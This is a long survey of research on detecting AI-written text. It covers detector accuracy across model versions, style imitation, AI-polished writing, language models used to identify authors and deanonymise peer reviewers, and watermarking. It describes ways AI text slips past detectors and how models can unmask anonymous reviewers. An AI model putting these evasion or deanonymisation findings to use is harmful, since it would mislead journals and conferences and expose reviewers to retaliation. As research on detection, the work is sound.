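Nakajima and Mizuno then tested the updated detector, Pangram 3.3.2, on 400 rewrites by each of their 23 versions. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. The share of rewrites it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. GPT-5 had nearly escaped the detectors trained on earlier OpenAI models, yet it was the easiest for Pangram to detect. Release dates probably explain this. GPT-5 had been out for nine months when Pangram 3.3.2 appeared in May 2026, while Muse-Glimmer came out three months after the detector, so Pangram could not have trained on Muse-Glimmer's text.

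The miss rate also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. Only 40 of the 400 papers were in the health sciences, so that figure is fairly uncertain.

The share of each version's rewrites that Pangram missed showed no significant trend by release date (rank correlation 0.25, *p* = 0.25). This result rules out a strong and steady decline in detection, but a moderate one could easily go unnoticed with only 23 versions.

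### Whether better models are harder to detect

Some evidence does point to a decline in detector accuracy. *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 detectors on 29 versions of seven model families, using news, stories, biomedical answers, social media posts and academic writing, and concluded that text from more advanced models in a family is harder to detect. For example, Fast-DetectGPT is a predictability test that needs no labelled examples. Its average AUROC fell from 0.80 on the first version of GPT-4o to 0.74 on the latest, and from 0.91 on Claude 3 Haiku to 0.65 on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

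Other families in the same test moved the other way. From Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5, the AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.83. The two Haiku models also show why one detector's decline is weak evidence about the text itself. On academic writing, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC dropped from 0.94 for the older Haiku to 0.46 for the newer one, slightly worse than guessing. RADAR, a trained detector, improved from 0.67 to 0.82 on the same texts. Whatever had changed in Claude's academic writing hid it from one method and exposed it to the other. (Each of these figures comes from 150 AI texts and 150 human ones.)

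Tests on different kinds of detector also show no steady decline in accuracy. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) describes a detector that measures how much the transitions between sentences vary. It was 89% accurate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 69% on the older GPT-5, without having trained on either. In *LLMTrace* (2025), detectors did better on newer models. The paper warns against drawing conclusions from this, because its oldest models were small open ones that were scarce in the training data, while the newest were well represented. The same imbalance can produce a false decline when most of a detector's training data comes from older models.

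A model's release date is a poor measure of its quality. Muse-Glimmer was the newest model in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, but it has 30 billion parameters and Meta designed it to run on a user's own device. GPT-5.6 Sol came out about seven weeks earlier and is probably at least as capable, yet detectors trained on earlier OpenAI models caught it more than 85% of the time. The largest drop in the study therefore probably didn't come from the best model.

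Muse-Glimmer may have been hard to catch because it changed less of the original abstracts. Its rewrites and Qwen2.5's stayed closest to the originals on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and GPT-5's strayed furthest. A single detector trained on all 23 versions did worst on Muse-Glimmer and second worst on Qwen2.5, which fits this explanation. Faithfulness to the original is a kind of quality, so this result could still support the claim that better text is harder to detect. But a model that stays faithful by leaving more of the author's text alone would not be equally hard to detect when writing a paper from scratch.

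Rewrites are also a limited test of the original argument, because the models started from correct human findings and had few chances to make the scientific errors that better models avoid. Two people who compared 80 rewrites with the originals still noticed missing details, lost qualifications and, in one case, a laboratory procedure that was not in the original. Nakajima and Mizuno did not measure how often such faults occurred in each version, so their results cannot show whether rewrites with fewer faults were harder to detect.

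The results from their best detectors also don't rule out a slow convergence with human writing. Those detectors catch nearly every version 99.9% of the time, so a model's text could move much closer to human text before the rate fell noticeably. A better test would use short passages and little training data, keep both the same for every version, and rank the models by measured writing quality instead of date. In the smaller experiment, detectors trained on the version being tested caught 99.0% of GPT-5's rewrites and 84.6% of Muse-Glimmer's, but two models are not enough to show a trend.

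### Keeping a detector up to date

Detector developers can respond to a new model quickly. Pangram said it retrained its detector on GPT-4o within four days of the model's release in May 2024. But the update it announced as a fix for GPT-5.4 came almost ten weeks after that model's release.

A strategy that takes less work is to train on the first version of each model family and hope that later versions resemble it. Yu and colleagues found that this raised one detector's AUROC on a later GPT-4 from 0.81 to 0.86, but raised AUROC on GPT-4o by only about 0.01. Nakajima and Mizuno's results for detectors they never updated show that the strategy would have worked for Qwen but failed completely for OpenAI's models once GPT-5 came out.

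The training data must also keep text from old versions, since people still use them and their text stays in circulation. Nakajima and Mizuno compared several ways to cover all 23 versions at once.

| Method | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed | Median detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own 1% threshold | 11.9% | 1.4% | 100% |
| 23 detectors, with thresholds set jointly | 1.1% | 16.4% | 99.3% |
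| One detector trained on all versions | 0.8% | 33.8% | 97.2% |

Running 23 detectors on each human abstract gives it 23 chances of a false alarm. If each detector had a 1% false alarm rate and the false alarms were independent, 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%, of human abstracts would set off at least one. The actual figure was lower because some abstracts set off several. Stricter thresholds bring the combined rate back to about 1%, but the detectors then miss one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

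The single detector, trained on all 23 versions, missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although it had seen examples. It had the same amount of training text as the other detectors, so only about one example in 23 came from Muse-Glimmer. But when it was trained on every available rewrite, it missed 38% on average, and its results became erratic. A larger detector might do better, since these had only 125 million parameters. For most of the other versions, covering all 23 made detection only slightly worse.

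Ren and colleagues propose a method that needs no labelled examples of the new model's text. Given a collection of known human text and a batch of unlabelled submissions, the detector looks for a rule that flags as many submissions as possible without flagging any of the known human text. Submissions written by people resemble the known human text, so the rule mostly picks up features shared by the other submissions. On single sentences from arXiv abstracts, this worked about as well as training on labelled examples of the right model. An ordinary detector trained on Llama 3.3 text caught only 55% of another model's text. The method needs a batch with enough text from the new model, so it may suit a large conference but can't help a reader who has only one paper.

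A detector also needs human text that is still typical of how people write. To see how much ordinary change in human writing matters, Ren and colleagues trained a conventional detector on abstracts from 2010 and applied it to later ones, all from before ChatGPT. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020. Such high rates partly reflect the short texts and a lenient threshold, but the increase came entirely from changes in what people wrote. Developers can get examples of a new model's text by running the model. Ren and colleagues know of no way to collect human text from 2026 except to pay people to write under conditions that rule out AI, and they note that paid writing would differ from what people otherwise write.

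## Text that imitates an author or mixes human and AI work

A user can make AI text harder to detect without changing the model, by asking it to imitate a particular writer or giving it a human draft to reword. Neither method makes the science or mathematics more correct, so when a detector misses such text, we learn little about whether higher quality makes AI writing harder to detect.

### Epoch AI's test of imitation

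Lee (2026) tested imitation for Epoch AI, using five passages of about 500 words from each of 99 authors: 33 bloggers, 33 fiction writers and 33 scientists with papers on arXiv. All the passages predate ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read an author's five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. The same model then wrote a second piece on that subject from a request of a few words, without the samples. This produced 297 pairs, each with an imitation and a plain version.

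The table shows the share of AI passages that three commercial detectors missed.

| Detector | Plain request | All imitations | Fiction | Blogs | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 10% | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 1% | 11% | 2% | 6% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 18% | 5% | 19% | 29% |

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, 16 of them fiction, and did worse than the other two on both kinds of error.

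Each genre's percentage is based on only 99 passages, 33 from each model. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, or 48%, but with so few passages the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. It missed only four of Claude's and five of GPT-5.5's, so most of its misses in science were Gemini's. Originality.ai had the most difficulty with GPT-5.5.

The results also depend on how one counts "Mixed" verdicts, which Pangram and GPTZero give to text they classify as part human and part AI. Lee counted them as misses, because a model had written all of the text in those passages. An editor who investigates any paper that isn't clearly human would count them as catches. That would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. It would add no false alarms in this test, since neither detector labeled any human passage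 "Mixed".

### Why scientific imitations were the hardest to catch

Epoch AI doesn't explain the result in science. It can't be fully explained by technical prose leaving writers fewer choices than fiction does, because the detectors caught almost every scientific passage that came from a plain request. The only miss was one passage of 99, by GPTZero.

The five samples may help a model more with scientific writing. Without samples, a model asked for a scientific passage may write something more like an encyclopedia entry than a research paper. Five passages from real papers show it the notation, the impersonal tone and how much a specialist leaves unexplained. Most of this belongs to the genre rather than the author, and it is easier to copy than a novelist's voice. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) describes an earlier study that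 fits this explanation, in which models imitated ordinary people better in news articles and emails than in blogs and forum posts. One could test the explanation by showing the model passages by five other scientists in the same field. If the detectors still missed about a quarter of the results, the model would be benefiting from the genre rather than the author's personal style.

Weaknesses in the detectors probably explain some of the misses too. Huang and colleagues ran the same version of Pangram on the LaTeX source of passages by five leading models. Going by its own labels, Pangram caught 58% of ordinary paragraphs and only 13% of proofs. Those models had seen the rest of the human author's paper, a much larger sample than five passages, yet SnapJudge, which was trained on such papers, caught more than 90% of both kinds of text. A miss by a general detector therefore doesn't show that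 a text is indistinguishable from human writing. Someone would have to train a detector on scientific imitations and test it on new ones to find out how much of the gap imitation closes.

### Sounding like an author and passing as human

Epoch AI measured whether imitations escaped detectors, while Gupta and Ishihara measured how closely they resembled the author's own writing. They gave six models sample reviews from each of 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen for their consistent style, and asked for new reviews in the same style. A separate program turned each review into a list of numbers representing its style, and the distance between two lists measured how much the styles differed. Human reviews were 0.20 apart on average when the same person wrote both, and 0.37 apart when different people did. An imitation counted as a success if it fell within 0.26 of the author's real reviews, the cut-off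 that best separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

Gemini 3 Pro appeared to imitate the reviewers best, but it reused whole sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than the reviewers repeated themselves. The other models' reviews were mostly quite different from the human ones. Reviewers with a very consistent style were easier to imitate, but an unusual style made no reliable difference.

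Copying might also explain some of the results in Epoch AI's test, where Pangram and GPTZero had the most trouble with scientific imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later version of the same model. If those passages contain many phrases from the samples, a verdict of "human" is partly correct, because a person wrote those phrases. Comparing each imitation with its five samples would show how much Gemini copied.

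An imitation of a scientist's writing could also escape Pangram if it read like an average paper in the field, even if it matched that scientist's style poorly. Comparing it with the scientist's earlier papers might still reveal the imitation, but Gupta and Ishihara's evidence comes from product reviews, and scientists in one field may be harder to tell apart than reviewers.

### How polishing hides a model's habits

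About two-thirds of the writing requests to ChatGPT were to edit, critique, translate or otherwise modify the user's own text, according to an OpenAI study cited in *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025).

The resulting AI-polished text is hard to detect because the model's habits, though unchanged, affect less of the text. The model in the earlier examples picks its favourite wording 70% of the time, where people pick it 50% of the time. If it rewords only a random quarter of the free choices in a human draft, the favourite wording appears in 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 70% = 55% of cases. To a detector, this looks the same as text written from scratch by a model whose habits are much closer to human ones. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, the detection rate falls from 58% to 4% for a proof with 40 choices, and from nearly 100% to 69% for a paper with 800 choices.

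*MixDetect* (2026) measures the scope of AI editing separately from its intensity and multiplies the two to get an overall amount. A paper with one completely rewritten section could therefore get the same overall score as a paper with light changes on every line, although a journal might treat them very differently.

It may also be impossible to say which words are the model's. Thai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mixed text. In the first, a person and a model write separate paragraphs, so each word has a single author. In the second, a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, so both contribute to every sentence and it makes no sense to label each word as human or AI. For this second kind, they trained a detector, EditLens, to estimate how much a model had changed the human original, on a scale from 0 to 1, using only the finished text. One round of AI editing raised the score of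 human text by 0.38 on average but lowered the score of AI text by only 0.05, so EditLens responds to a model's influence and not just to any revision.

Editing also seems to leave different traces from writing, not just weaker ones. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* reports that 14 simple measures of style separated AI-edited text from fully AI-generated text with an AUROC of 0.98, but from human text with only 0.80. The larger version of EditLens had the opposite strengths, scoring 0.85 on the first task and 0.97 on the second. A detector that can identify whether a model was involved in a text may therefore be worse at identifying whether the model wrote all of it.

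Detection does not always get easier as a model edits more of a text. In *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models edit human documents in eight steps, from 15% of the sentences to all of them. The partly edited versions were often harder to classify than either the original or the final version. On scientific abstracts, the predictability test Fast-DetectGPT flagged 17.5% of the originals but only 7.8% of the versions with a quarter of their sentences edited. Bsharat and colleagues found detection particularly difficult around the halfway point. But each step also used a different kind of edit, and the halfway step shortened sentences, which may have mattered as much as the proportion of sentences edited.

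### When a flag on polished text is an error

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed. After Gemini 3 Flash reworked each abstract in what they call a light edit, Pangram flagged 64.4% of the results and GPTZero flagged 37.6%. When the model wrote new abstracts from the articles themselves, Pangram flagged 97.4% and GPTZero flagged 84.3%.

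For the "light" edit, the model was told to rewrite the abstract so that it sounded better and more human, with no limit on the changes. Karr and colleagues acknowledge that this is closer to rewriting than to correcting grammar. The 64.4% is therefore a poor estimate for authors who only ask a model to fix mistakes.

Whether these flags are errors depends on what counts as AI text. If it includes anything a model has reworded, Pangram correctly flagged 64.4% of the edited abstracts and missed the other 35.6%. If it includes only text whose content came from a model, Pangram wrongly flagged 64.4% and correctly left the rest unflagged. Karr and colleagues give both readings and warn against combining them in one error table, since they assign opposite labels to the same texts.

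Some conferences ban all use of language models in peer reviews, while others allow reviewers to polish what they have written. For *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had several models polish reviews that people wrote in 2017 or earlier. In the harder part of their collection, which used newer models and more varied instructions, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", 74.7% "Human" and the rest "Mixed". The table compares the errors under each rule. For the reviews, "Mixed" counts as a violation under a ban but not under a rule that allows polishing.

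| Polished text | Detector | Violations missed if all AI use is banned | Authors wrongly flagged if polishing is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, 2013–2015 (Karr and colleagues) | Pangram | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Abstracts, 2013–2015 (Karr and colleagues) | GPTZero | 62.4% | 37.6% |
| Peer reviews (Saha and colleagues) | Pangram | 74.7% | 3.1% |
| Peer reviews (Saha and colleagues) | GPTZero | 10.5% | 3.4% |

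The two Pangram figures for wrongly flagged authors, 64.4% and 3.1%, differ by a factor of about 20. The instructions given to the models probably explain much of the difference. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the structure, meaning and technical content, and discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. Karr and colleagues counted every abstract that scored at least 0.5 as flagged, while Saha and colleagues counted only those labelled "AI". The texts and the versions of Pangram also differed. A false-positive rate for "AI-polished text" therefore means very little unless the reader knows what the model was told to do.

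Earlier detectors reacted to much smaller changes. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, a 2025 test of polished writing, Pangram flagged 43% of human texts and GPTZero flagged 65% after an old, small model was asked to make extremely minor edits. Saha and colleagues found that corrections like Grammarly's no longer caused a notable number of false accusations, but translation by a language model still did. This matters for scientists who draft in another language and use a model to translate their work into English.

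NeurIPS 2025 had over 75,000 reviews, so even a 3% error rate would have meant about 2,250 false accusations if reviewers had polished all of them. A detector has more text to judge in a whole paper. The position-paper track of NeurIPS 2026 rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, partly because Pangram had flagged a large share of the passages in each. If Pangram wrongly flags an average of 3.1% of polished passages, then at most 6.2% of polished papers can have half or more of their passages flagged, because a larger share would raise the average above 3.1%. The true figure would be far lower if errors within a paper were independent, but Saha and colleagues point out that an author's style could cause the same error repeatedly.

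Software that disguises AI text got over 96% of AI-written or AI-edited abstracts past both detectors in Karr and colleagues' test. But Pangram still labelled 93% of disguised AI reviews "AI" or "Mixed" in Saha and colleagues' test.

The results for recent abstracts are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how their authors wrote them. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the unedited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Since they flagged none of the older ones, most of these flags probably reflect real use of AI, although some authors may have picked up the models' vocabulary. The rates also varied by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of recent theology abstracts. It caught 92% of edited abstracts in theology and 74% in chemistry, but that difference is too small to explain a more than tenfold gap in the flag rates. Theologians may have used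 AI more for their abstracts, or their ordinary writing may now be more likely to set off the detector.

### Whose ideas and whose words

The edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 show fairly directly that these detectors measure a model's effect on the text, not who did the research. The research was finished years before the model edited the abstracts, and neither detector flagged the originals, so any flag on an edited version must come from the model's edits. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' detectors still flagged most of the AI proofs that a model had judged equivalent to the human original.

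The reverse case matters at least as much in mathematics. If a model finds a proof and a mathematician writes it up in their own words, a detector trained on wording should classify the text as human. That would be correct about the prose, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the mathematician found the proof. When a journal assigns credit, who found the proof usually matters more than who wrote it up.

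Asking a model to help with wording can change the content. Saha and colleagues found that models asked to polish a review sometimes added new points, so a reviewer who wanted only better English could end up submitting a criticism they had never considered. Models added points more often when they also had the paper under review, when nobody had told them to keep the content unchanged, or when the word limit was longer than the draft. Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews from such loosely worded requests "AI".

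People can also supply the main ideas and leave most of the writing to a model. In the same study, models expanded a reviewer's key points, about 163 words on average, into reviews of about 679 words. In the harder part of the collection, Pangram labelled 92.6% of these reviews "AI" and only 5.8% "Mixed", even though a person had made the main judgements. Saha and colleagues argue that public estimates of AI-generated reviews, such as Pangram's figure of 21% for the ICLR 2026 conference, probably include many such reviews.

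Ideas can also have mixed origins. Huang and colleagues say that they proposed their paper's research questions and ideas themselves, but that some of the ideas emerged from discussions with AI. Analyzing the paper's wording could not show which ideas those were.

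## Stronger models as detectors and identifiers of authors

The detectors discussed so far are separate programs that developers have to retrain when new models appear. Anyone can also paste a text into a language model and ask who wrote it. If models get better at answering that question as they get better at writing, progress in AI weakens the four-step argument as well as supporting it.

One reason to expect this is that predicting the next token is easier for a model that can infer from the opening of a text what sort of writer produced it. Another is that newer models have trained on a web that contains far more AI text.

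The blogger n8programs tried to separate these two causes in *AI Has an Eye for AI*, using research credits from Pangram. The models classified 100 passages, half of them AI-written, and could give only a one-word answer. GPT-4 got 52% right, about the same as guessing, while the leading GPT and Claude models of early 2026 got more than 90%. When the prompt included four labelled examples each of human and AI writing, GPT-4's score rose to 85%. Its low score without examples seems to have come more from a lack of exposure to AI text than from an inability to recognise it.

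### One prompt, 72 models

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. A model is given one document, with no web access and no samples for comparison, and must judge separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. It must list its observations with quotations, weigh them, name the deciding factor, and estimate what share of the ideas and what share of the prose came from AI. A share of at least one half counts as AI.

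The documents came from 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, web pages and academic writing. Ten models judged 36,427 documents, and 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 judged a sample of 860. The table gives results for the full collection.

| Detector | Fully AI texts caught | English human texts wrongly flagged | Human ideas in AI prose: prose caught |
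|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% | 82.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% | 62.5% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% | not scored |

Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 human texts as AI-written and Pangram flagged none, a difference too small to rank them. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on the last column because Pangram ignores the lightest edits, while the datasets count any model-edited text as AI prose, even if only 2% of the words changed.

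Older models did much worse. On the sample of 860, GPT-4o labelled both the prose and the ideas correctly 27% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, reached 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 91%. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with a general index of capability. But more capable models usually have newer training data, so this correlation cannot show whether capability or newer data improves detection.

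### Ideas, and the missing proofs

GPT-6.1 Sol was 90% accurate at judging whether a document's ideas came from a human or an AI, against 87% for IdeaLens, a detector trained for that purpose. These averages give equal weight to all four combinations of human and AI ideas and prose. The combination of AI ideas and human prose had only 50 documents, all of them short stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI ideas in 98% of these stories, GPT-6.1 Sol in 72% and Gemini 4 Carbon in 62%.

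A mathematician who writes up a model's proof combines AI ideas with human prose, but the result for stories may not carry over to proofs. The models treated explicit morals as a sign of AI ideas and precise technical detail as a sign of human ones. A proof has no moral, and it is full of precise technical detail whether a human or a model found it.

The detection results may not carry over to proofs either. Desai and colleagues do not report accuracy by genre, and none of their datasets consists of mathematical proofs. About a quarter of their documents are peer reviews, and another 1,607 are original or edited abstracts from the study by Karr and colleagues. The documents also include the scientific imitations from Epoch AI's test, but only 19, all human-written, come from the dataset of research papers. Pangram 4 did very well on general prose but missed most of the proofs in Huang and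 colleagues' test, so prompted models could have the same weakness.

The models may also have recognised some human texts from their training data. To check this, Desai and colleagues used 200 stories from after the training cutoffs of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction. They did not run a similar check on technical prose.

### Which company's model

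In a second experiment, 34 models from 11 companies wrote stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Claude Fable 5.2 did best on the other eight companies, naming the right one for 35% of their models' texts, but it identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

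The 98% is the share of those companies' texts that the models recognised, which is different from how often a given answer is right. When Claude Fable 5.2 answered "OpenAI", it was right only 39% of the time, because it also gave OpenAI most of the texts by xAI and MiniMax. (In ordinary use OpenAI's models produce a larger share of AI text than in this experiment, so the answer would probably be right more often.)

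Some of these mistakes probably occur because the models write alike. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified 93% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but none of those by its successor, Kimi K3, nearly all of which it attributed to Claude. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained K3 on output from a Claude model, and K3 was also closest to Claude in a separate comparison of word frequencies and punctuation.

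Punctuation comes up often in the models' explanations. In news articles, for instance, GPT models tend to leave out the comma before "and" in a list, while Claude puts spaces around its dashes. A journal's copy editor would correct both habits. The experiment included no technical writing, so it is unclear how much evidence of authorship would remain in a published paper.

### Which person

Naming a human author should be much harder, because the model has to pick one person out of everyone who writes. Desai and colleagues tested this on 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorised them. A co-author who was one of the conference's programme chairs ran the test with ethics approval and did not share the reviews with the other researchers. Claude Fable 5.2 named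 the right reviewer 55% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 49% of the time.

Claude Fable 5.2 also named at least one author of 46% of 120 papers on language technology from October 2026. The researchers had removed the names, affiliations, acknowledgements and bibliographies, but kept the in-text citations.

Much of the models' success at identifying who wrote a paper probably comes from knowing who works on what. Claude Opus 5.5 was given only the titles and abstracts of 34 papers that Pangram labelled human, and had to name two people working on each problem. At least one was an author in 53% of cases, compared with 76% when the model was given the full text and had to say who wrote it. Given only five keywords, it named an author in 12% of cases. Rewording all the papers with Gemini 4 Argon to hide their authors made little difference, lowering the share for which Claude Opus 5.5 named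 an author from 35% to 31%. On a set of unpublished reviews by six researchers, the same treatment cut its accuracy from 41% to about 16%, so wording seems to matter more in reviews.

Human authors also seem harder to identify when their prose is AI-written. Claude Fable 5.2 named an author for 85% of the papers that Pangram labelled human, 41% of the mixed ones and 13% of those labelled AI. These groups are small, and the difference may instead arise because well-known researchers use AI less for their writing.

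Accuracy depends heavily on how much of a person's writing was in the training data. Outsiders can't inspect that data, so Desai and colleagues gave each model a name and asked it to rate its familiarity with the person from 0 to 3. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, it named the account behind 2% of comments by people with no activity in that forum over a year, and 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts. Longer reasoning helped most with accounts the model was only slightly familiar with, raising its accuracy from 8% to 38%.

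### What this does to anonymous review

In double-blind review, authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. This anonymity was never completely secure. Desai and colleagues cite a 2003 study that identified authors from their citations alone 40–45% of the time. Such methods took some expertise, but now a reviewer can paste a paper into a chat window and ask who wrote it. Reviewers may also have a few likely authors in mind already. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested that situation. Language models picked the right author 42% of the time, and human researchers did so 11% of the time.

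Models are most likely to identify famous authors, and double-blind review is partly meant to stop those authors from getting favorable treatment. A doctoral student with two papers is still hard to identify. Senior reviewers are also easier to identify than junior ones, so they run a greater risk of retaliation from authors whose papers they rejected.

Someone trying to identify an author can also ignore the model's low-confidence guesses. On the public texts, which included papers, signed reviews, stories and Reddit comments, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it stated at least 25% confidence. Models refused fewer than 2% of these requests when the researchers sent them through the companies' APIs. Reviewers can have a model reword their reviews, but only where the conference allows it.

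Even if a model names a text's author, that is poor proof that a person wrote it, because a model that can recognise a writer may also be able to imitate them. Given only a username and a forum, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users. For 45% of the users it was familiar with and had identified from real comments, it later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real person.

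### Whether readers are gaining on writers

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld reopened to submissions after finding what it considers an adequate way to separate human from AI stories, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026) in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*. They add that no one knows how long it will work.

The rise from 27% to 91% shows that newer models read better than older ones, since every model was tested on the same 860 documents. It doesn't account for how much AI writing has improved, so it doesn't show whether detection is getting easier overall. Measuring both changes would require testing each generation of reading models on text from each generation of writing models. The detection rates in this table are invented and assume the same false-positive rate throughout.

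| | Proofs by 2025 models | Proofs by 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model as reader | 60% | 20% |
| 2026 model as reader | 90% | 40% |

The newer reader is better in both columns. But the best reader of 2025 caught 60% of that year's proofs, and the best reader of 2026 catches only 40% of that year's, so the writers have improved faster than the readers. The readers would be keeping up if the same-year detection rate held steady or rose over several generations, with the length and subject of the texts held fixed.

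For the writers to win outright, their text would have to be indistinguishable to retrained detectors as well as to these readers.

The little evidence on how well current models detect text by current models is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the prose of the 200 recent stories, half of which they had written themselves, with 99% and 97% accuracy. Results were weaker on 1,000 American news articles from November 2026, of which Pangram labelled 188 AI. Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95% of those 188, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged only 78%. Newer generators or human editing could explain the misses, but so could errors by Pangram, since nobody knows who wrote the articles.

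Bradley Emi, a co-author of the study, works at Pangram, which also supplied credits for the research. Results that treat Pangram's labels as ground truth, as in the news test, therefore need to be read with care. His affiliation is less reason to doubt the main result, which is unlikely to help Pangram's business. At list prices, GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram costs $376.

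A better detector can only approach the accuracy limit set by the total variation distance between human and AI text, whereas a model that writes more like humans lowers that limit. A developer could even use a strong detector to train such a model, by rewarding text that the detector classifies as human. The model's writing might then become more human, or it might only pick up new patterns that this particular detector misses.

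For technical prose, a useful first step would be to give Claude Fable 5.2 the proofs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that Huang and colleagues' detectors missed, mixed with human proofs too recent to be in its training data.

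## Watermarks and their limits in exact text

The detection methods described so far look for differences from human writing that a model leaves by accident, and better models may leave fewer of them. A provider adds a watermark on purpose, so it would still work on a model that wrote exactly like a mathematician.

A watermark changes how the program that runs a model picks each token. Suppose the model gives "hence" and "so" a probability of one half each. Normally the program draws a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, it calculates that number from a secret key and the last few tokens. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recalculate them and check whether the words in a text fit them.

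Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game feels the same to them, but someone who knows the digits could work out from a record of the moves where they came from. The longer the record, the less likely it is to match by chance. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a technical post by the French AI company Mistral, uses the example of coin flips generated from a key. A fair coin would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching 12 of those flips in a row.

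A model without a watermark already leaves the choice between synonyms to chance, and the best watermarks keep each word's probability the same on average over all possible keys. This weakens the law firm ArentFox Schiff's objection, in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a watermarked model picks a word because of a key rather than because it fits best. Readers also don't seem to notice the best watermarks. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had people compare marked and unmarked answers 6,000 times in five languages and found no perceptible difference in quality.

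### Aaronson's rule

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the approach in 2022. Sander and colleagues describe the rule, known as Gumbel-max sampling, which works like this:

1. For every token that could come next, the program calculates a number *R* between 0 and 1 from the key, the last few tokens and the candidate itself.
2. It raises each *R* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that candidate.
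3. It writes the candidate with the highest result.

Suppose "hence" has a probability of 0.7 and "so" has 0.3, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.8. Then "hence" scores 0.5^(1/0.7), or 0.37, and "so" scores 0.8^(1/0.3), or 0.48. The program writes "so" because its score is higher. The numbers would change with the preceding words, and over many contexts the program would write "hence" 70% of the time.

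The candidate with the highest *R*^(1/*p*) is also the one with the lowest −ln(*R*)/*p*. If *R* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at an average rate of *p*. Among several such events, the chance that a given one comes first is its share of the total rate. The probabilities add up to 1, so each candidate is chosen with probability *p*.

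To check a text, the detector recalculates *R* for each token and adds up −ln(1 − *R*). In text written without the key, each token contributes 1 on average. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *R*, so a choice between two equally likely words contributes 1.5 on average. A token with a probability of 1 still contributes only 1 on average, because the program would have written it with any key. By the earlier formula for the length of text a detector needs, catching 95% of marked texts with 1% false positives takes roughly 70 choices between two equally likely words.

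The score of unmarked text on this test follows a gamma distribution, so the threshold for any false-positive rate can be calculated, whereas a trained detector's threshold has to be estimated from a sample of human writing. A mathematician who writes in stock phrases or in a second language is therefore no more likely than anyone else to be flagged. As the engineer Sean Goedecke notes, a person is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce a watermark by accident.

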